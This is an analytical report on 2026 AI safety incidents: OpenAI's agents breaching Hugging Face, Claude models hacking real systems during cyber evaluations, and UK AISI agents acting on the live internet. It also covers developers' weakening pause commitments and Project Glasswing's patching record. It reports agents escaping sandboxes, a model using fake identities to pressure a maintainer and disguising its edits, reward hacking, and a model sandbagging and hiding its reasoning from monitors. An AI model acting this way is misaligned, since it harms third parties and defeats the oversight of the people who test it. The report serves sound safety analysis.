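OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, OpenAI opened a security incident. It then rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and the message board was back by 8 July.

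OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered its role only on 19 July, the day its agents gained administrator access to part of its own cloud. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and learned that they were already invalid.

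OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs but not on these evaluations. It now estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI tested a version it had improved using what it knew about the incident. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings, so the training may have taught them some of this behaviour.

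OpenAI paused some training and quarantined the research model's weights. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Another OpenAI agent still got around its internet restrictions in September.

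OpenAI published its findings in unusual detail and asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate independently. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the discovery on 19 July, which reveal the most about OpenAI's own conduct.

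### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open. Three different models were involved:

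- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
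- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic finds mildly encouraging, though it warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The earliest incidents date from April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice them. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them either. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and contacted the organisations four days later. It promised to monitor tests more closely and check outside suppliers more strictly, and it began arranging a review by METR.

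Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude mostly believed that it was attacking a simulation. This is a reasonable defence of the model but a weaker one of the company, which could have checked whether the test machines were online and watched the tests as they ran.

Much less is known about Meta's case. Axios reports only that Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

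### UK AISI's test on the live internet

UK AISI had a similar incident that July, although it exists to study such risks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a challenge in which agents had to break into a simulated network, which UK AISI ran 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it disabled the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

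| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

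Mythos 5, whose developer has the best safety rating, misbehaved in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Most of the misbehavior came from one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

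UK AISI caught the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Commercial pressure therefore can't fully explain the companies' failures, because a government body with no product to sell made a similar mistake.

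### How the promises to pause weakened

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that pledge in February with commitments that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

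- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- **Every competitor near that level has strong protections.** Anthropic "will meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors," and will wait until it can.

Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation the weakest-link argument is about. The second promise doesn't apply when a competitor is careless. The first requires clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, which would be hard to find in an industry where the lead typically changes every seven weeks. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version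 3.4, describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the weakest-link argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic (2026) adds separately that it is often hard to tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, that governments have acted slowly, and that one company may be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

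These reasons are serious, and a pause that only gave xAI the lead might well make the world less safe. But they weaken the objection, whose supporters expect careful leaders to make careless followers matter less. Anthropic's policy releases it from its promise to wait when a careless follower is close behind. Anthropic did keep some commitments that apply whatever others do, including protections against chemical and biological misuse and regular public reports on risk.

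Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that the other companies had also weakened their commitments. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors," and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework.

Google DeepMind (2025) presents its latest update, from April 2026, as an improvement that adds warning levels for less extreme risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment by frontierrisk, agrees that the update is better overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

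Meta's change is harder to interpret. Meta promised in its *Frontier AI Framework* that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger, "we will stop development." In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the same sentence instead commits Meta to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1." Those measures could include stopping, so the new wording doesn't prove that Meta abandoned the pledge, although the institute's reviewer judged that Meta had backslid too. The new framework is stricter in one respect, because its thresholds apply to models that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic plot, while the old ones applied to models that would "uniquely enable" one.

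Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a shared pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But the institute points out that these offers take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries stop at the same time, on terms they can all verify.

A company can also hold back without a binding promise, as OpenAI did for several weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Such a promise matters most when stopping would be expensive and the company has not recently had an embarrassing accident.

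### Reckless, or just more capable and more open?

A harsh reading of this record is that the leading developers are reckless and look careful only beside worse ones. They gave models that could break into computers a weakly controlled test environment and did not monitor them in real time. OpenAI continued after several warnings, and Anthropic searched its old records only after a competitor's scandal. Most of the missing precautions were ordinary, such as checking a network connection or turning on monitoring.

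On a kinder reading, the leaders have more incidents on record because they have the most capable models and disclose more about them. The number of known incidents depends on much more than how dangerous a developer's models are:

known incidents = test runs × incidents per run × share found × share disclosed

Suppose a careful developer does 100,000 runs with one incident in every 20,000. It finds four of its five incidents and publishes all four. A careless developer does 20,000 runs with one incident in every 2,000. It finds two of its ten incidents and publishes one. On each run, the careless developer's models are ten times as likely to cause an incident, but it has published only a quarter as many incidents.

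This bias could be large. The public might never have heard of Anthropic's three incidents if the company hadn't looked for them or had kept quiet. A developer that never searches its records has nothing to disclose, so the absence of similar reports from DeepSeek or Mistral is weak evidence about their models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes a related point in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, writing that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern."

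There is also some evidence that capability matters. All 19 actions in UK AISI's test came from two of the seven models, and both were among the strongest available. A weaker model might have the same tendency to cheat but fail to find a way out. This ability isn't limited to the leaders' models, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly bypassed a UK AISI sandbox in August.

The kinder reading is a good reason not to rank developers by their known incidents, but it does much less to support the fourth premise. Even if hidden incidents at other companies made OpenAI and Anthropic look better by comparison, these two companies' models would still have broken into real systems. Having the most capable models isn't much of an excuse either. The objection relies on careful companies reaching dangerous capabilities first, so their precautions have to be good enough for the models they have.

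A better defence is that the damage was limited and the companies learned from it. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot." If small accidents lead developers to fix their controls before a model can cause a catastrophe, today's inadequate care might become adequate in time. This requires that the early accidents are small and that someone notices them. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its own systems, and a volunteer who became suspicious stopped Mythos 5's malicious code, so in both cases someone outside the company that built the model caught the problem.

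### What would settle the question?

The clearest evidence would come from testing many developers' models on the same tasks, with the same tools and enough independent runs. If equally capable models misbehaved equally often regardless of developer, capability would explain most of the leaders' record. If one developer's models misbehaved much less often than the others, its training would explain the difference. UK AISI ran a similar test, but it included few runs and the agents influenced one another.

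Outside auditors could also search every developer's test records by the same method. This would remove most of the disclosure bias, because a company could no longer look better by searching or publishing less. Anthropic has urged other laboratories to conduct reviews like its own, but much of the bias remains when each company conducts and reports its own review. Laws that require companies to report incidents have the same weakness if companies aren't also required to look for them.

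How a company responds to a warning is better evidence of care than how many incidents it has, because the response depends less on how capable its models are. OpenAI first saw the message board almost eight weeks before the investigation that exposed the breach. That delay supports the harsh reading that OpenAI, at least, was not careful enough. But outsiders know about it only because OpenAI published the dates, and most other developers have published nothing comparable.

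Outside testers are currently poorly placed to fill the gap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that testers depend on companies for voluntary access and so "have to stay on their good side." Some get days with a new model instead of weeks. Their testing may also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use, and the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training because "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already."

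## What can a lead of a few months achieve?

The first developer to reach a dangerous ability usually has some months before an open-weight model matches it. In that time, the developer can warn governments, repair the weaknesses the ability exposes, help others build defences, and work out safety methods for later developers to copy. Repairs and defences protect people even from developers with no interest in safety, but safety methods protect them only if later developers adopt them.

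### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when frontier models show what bad actors will soon be able to do, and ends when that ability is widely available. Toner argues that any fixed level of AI ability becomes cheaper to match over time. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so trying to keep that ability scarce forever becomes steadily more intrusive and less effective. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect.

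She would use the buffer to strengthen society's defenses. Defending against cyber attacks means training the companies that run critical infrastructure, adding new defensive tools to widely used software, and planning how to recover. Defending against engineered diseases means screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing broad-spectrum medicines. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability at a given level of spread.

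Keeping frontier models private lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting a danger earlier. If an ability will spread five months after the leader has it, defenders have five months to prepare. A reliable forecast six months before the leader has it would give them eleven. Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

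### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. Under this effort, called Project Glasswing, the partners were to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

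Mythos Preview was well ahead at turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts it about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws is less certain. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked open-source tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, attackers could already find some of these flaws when Glasswing began, and the buffer was mainly the time before attackers could exploit them.

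The partners still found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Public records show the same surge. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. After revisions to the underlying data, Epoch AI put June at about 1,550, just over three times the old record, and July at about 2,500, five times the old record.

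Mythos Preview can't account for the whole rise in vulnerability disclosures. OpenAI began a similar programme in May, and organisations that spend more on searching will find more with any tool. Poleg finds in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* that the rise had begun by February. Anthropic's partners used the model before the April announcement, which may explain some of the disclosures in March but probably not those in February.

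### How much did anyone repair?

Counts of disclosed flaws don't measure how many vulnerable computers are now safe. A flaw can be disclosed before a patch exists or before users have installed it, and until they install it, the published details help attackers.

By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but Anthropic acknowledged a bottleneck in patching. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

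By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software and only 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes in the previous eight weeks. VulnCheck, a security company, calls this a staggering failure, which is too harsh because most of the findings were not yet public and many may not be real. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside reviewers had checked only 1,900 of about 23,000 findings as of May. But even among the 7,349 public findings, the ledger marked only 3% as fixed.

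Companies that repair their own code seem to do better than volunteers. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. With Anthropic's own findings, the total is about 135,000, and developers had released more than 9,300 patches for these flaws by October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws had been fixed. The partner figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

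VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. This could mean that defenders patched the others in time, which would make Glasswing a success, or that most were never much use to an attacker, which would make it look unnecessary.

Defenders are also getting less time to fix flaws before they become public. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because other models increasingly find the same ones, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Keeping a flaw secret for three months does little good if an attacker's model can find it in one month. Anthropic will allow longer for critical infrastructure, where updates are hard to install. Those systems need the longest buffer because an attacker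 with a similar model could exploit a flaw before the update is installed.

### The end of restricted access

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5. This was nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June.

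Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who finds a small gap in them is more likely to reach something harmless than something dangerous. Other developers could copy this method if they run their models on their own servers, but it can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a filter that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags ordinary programming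 more often.

Governments can therefore act within days of a warning, but acting quickly is not enough. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If that is right, the suspension denied attackers little and took Mythos 5 away from defenders who had just received it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's role was also unsettled. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

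OpenAI divided access in a similar way when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reserves advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and plans to add defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company added filters and monitoring to catch what the model doesn't refuse, and it sets stricter limits for users whose accounts look risky.

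OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access, since it reportedly sees sales of defensive cyber security as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). Customers may well use the model to protect themselves, but each new group with access makes misuse or theft of an account a little more likely. In October, Anthropic widened access too, by replacing Glasswing with a programme that has three levels of vetting. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the least restricted level, which is for those who test systems such as power grids and bank transfers.

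### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that the leader has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and each later follower has a 20% chance. Suppose also that the leader's early arrival lets society build defences that remove a share *r* of each follower's risk. With *n* followers, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.2(1 − *r*))ⁿ

All of these numbers are made up, and they serve only to show how the parts interact.

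| Share of each follower's risk removed | One follower | Five followers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 67.9% |
| A quarter | 16.7% | 56.5% |
| Three quarters | 6.9% | 24.2% |

With one follower, weak defences reduce the total risk of disaster from about 22% to about 17%, and good ones reduce it to about 7%. With five followers and weak defences, a disaster is more likely than not, even though the leader was careful and came first. To reduce the total risk to 10%, defences would have to remove about 59% of the risk from a single follower, or 92% of the risk from each of five.

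The formula assumes that the developers' risks are independent. But real developers copy one another's methods and could share the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, all five followers fail together or not at all, and the total risk under weak defences is 16.7%, the same as for one follower. A near miss could also make every later developer more careful.

Nobody knows what value of *r* Glasswing achieved, and the share of flaws patched is a poor substitute for it. A company that fixes three of its four serious flaws may be no safer if the fourth is enough to let an attacker in. But some attacks depend on a chain of flaws, and fixing any one of them can stop it.

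### Misuse and loss of control

The calculation applies better to misuse than to loss of control. A defence against misuse can be ready before a careless developer releases its model, and it works whatever that developer does. A patched server, for example, resists an attack equally well whether the attacker stole the model or downloaded it.

If the leader's own system escapes control, the disaster may happen before any follower builds a comparable system. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this danger. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than they are.

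Some defences help with both dangers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they combined at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI. Finding and fixing those flaws earlier might have stopped them. But the leader's newest model may find flaws that no earlier model could, and outside defenders won't yet have a model as good.

A lead helps prevent loss of control mainly by letting the developer slow down without losing first place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 20% chance of losing control of its first extremely powerful system, and that six months of safety work would halve that risk. A developer six months ahead can do the work and still finish first. If it spends those months making the system more capable instead, the risk remains at least 20%, however far behind its rivals are.

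OpenAI used its pauses in Astra's training partly to improve isolation, monitoring and the model's training to respect limits. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, with tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did.

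However, OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that Astra was told to do this and that it breaks safety rules less often than Sol. But good behaviour in tests is less reassuring when a model can hide its reasoning, so the next model may need more time for safety work than this one did.
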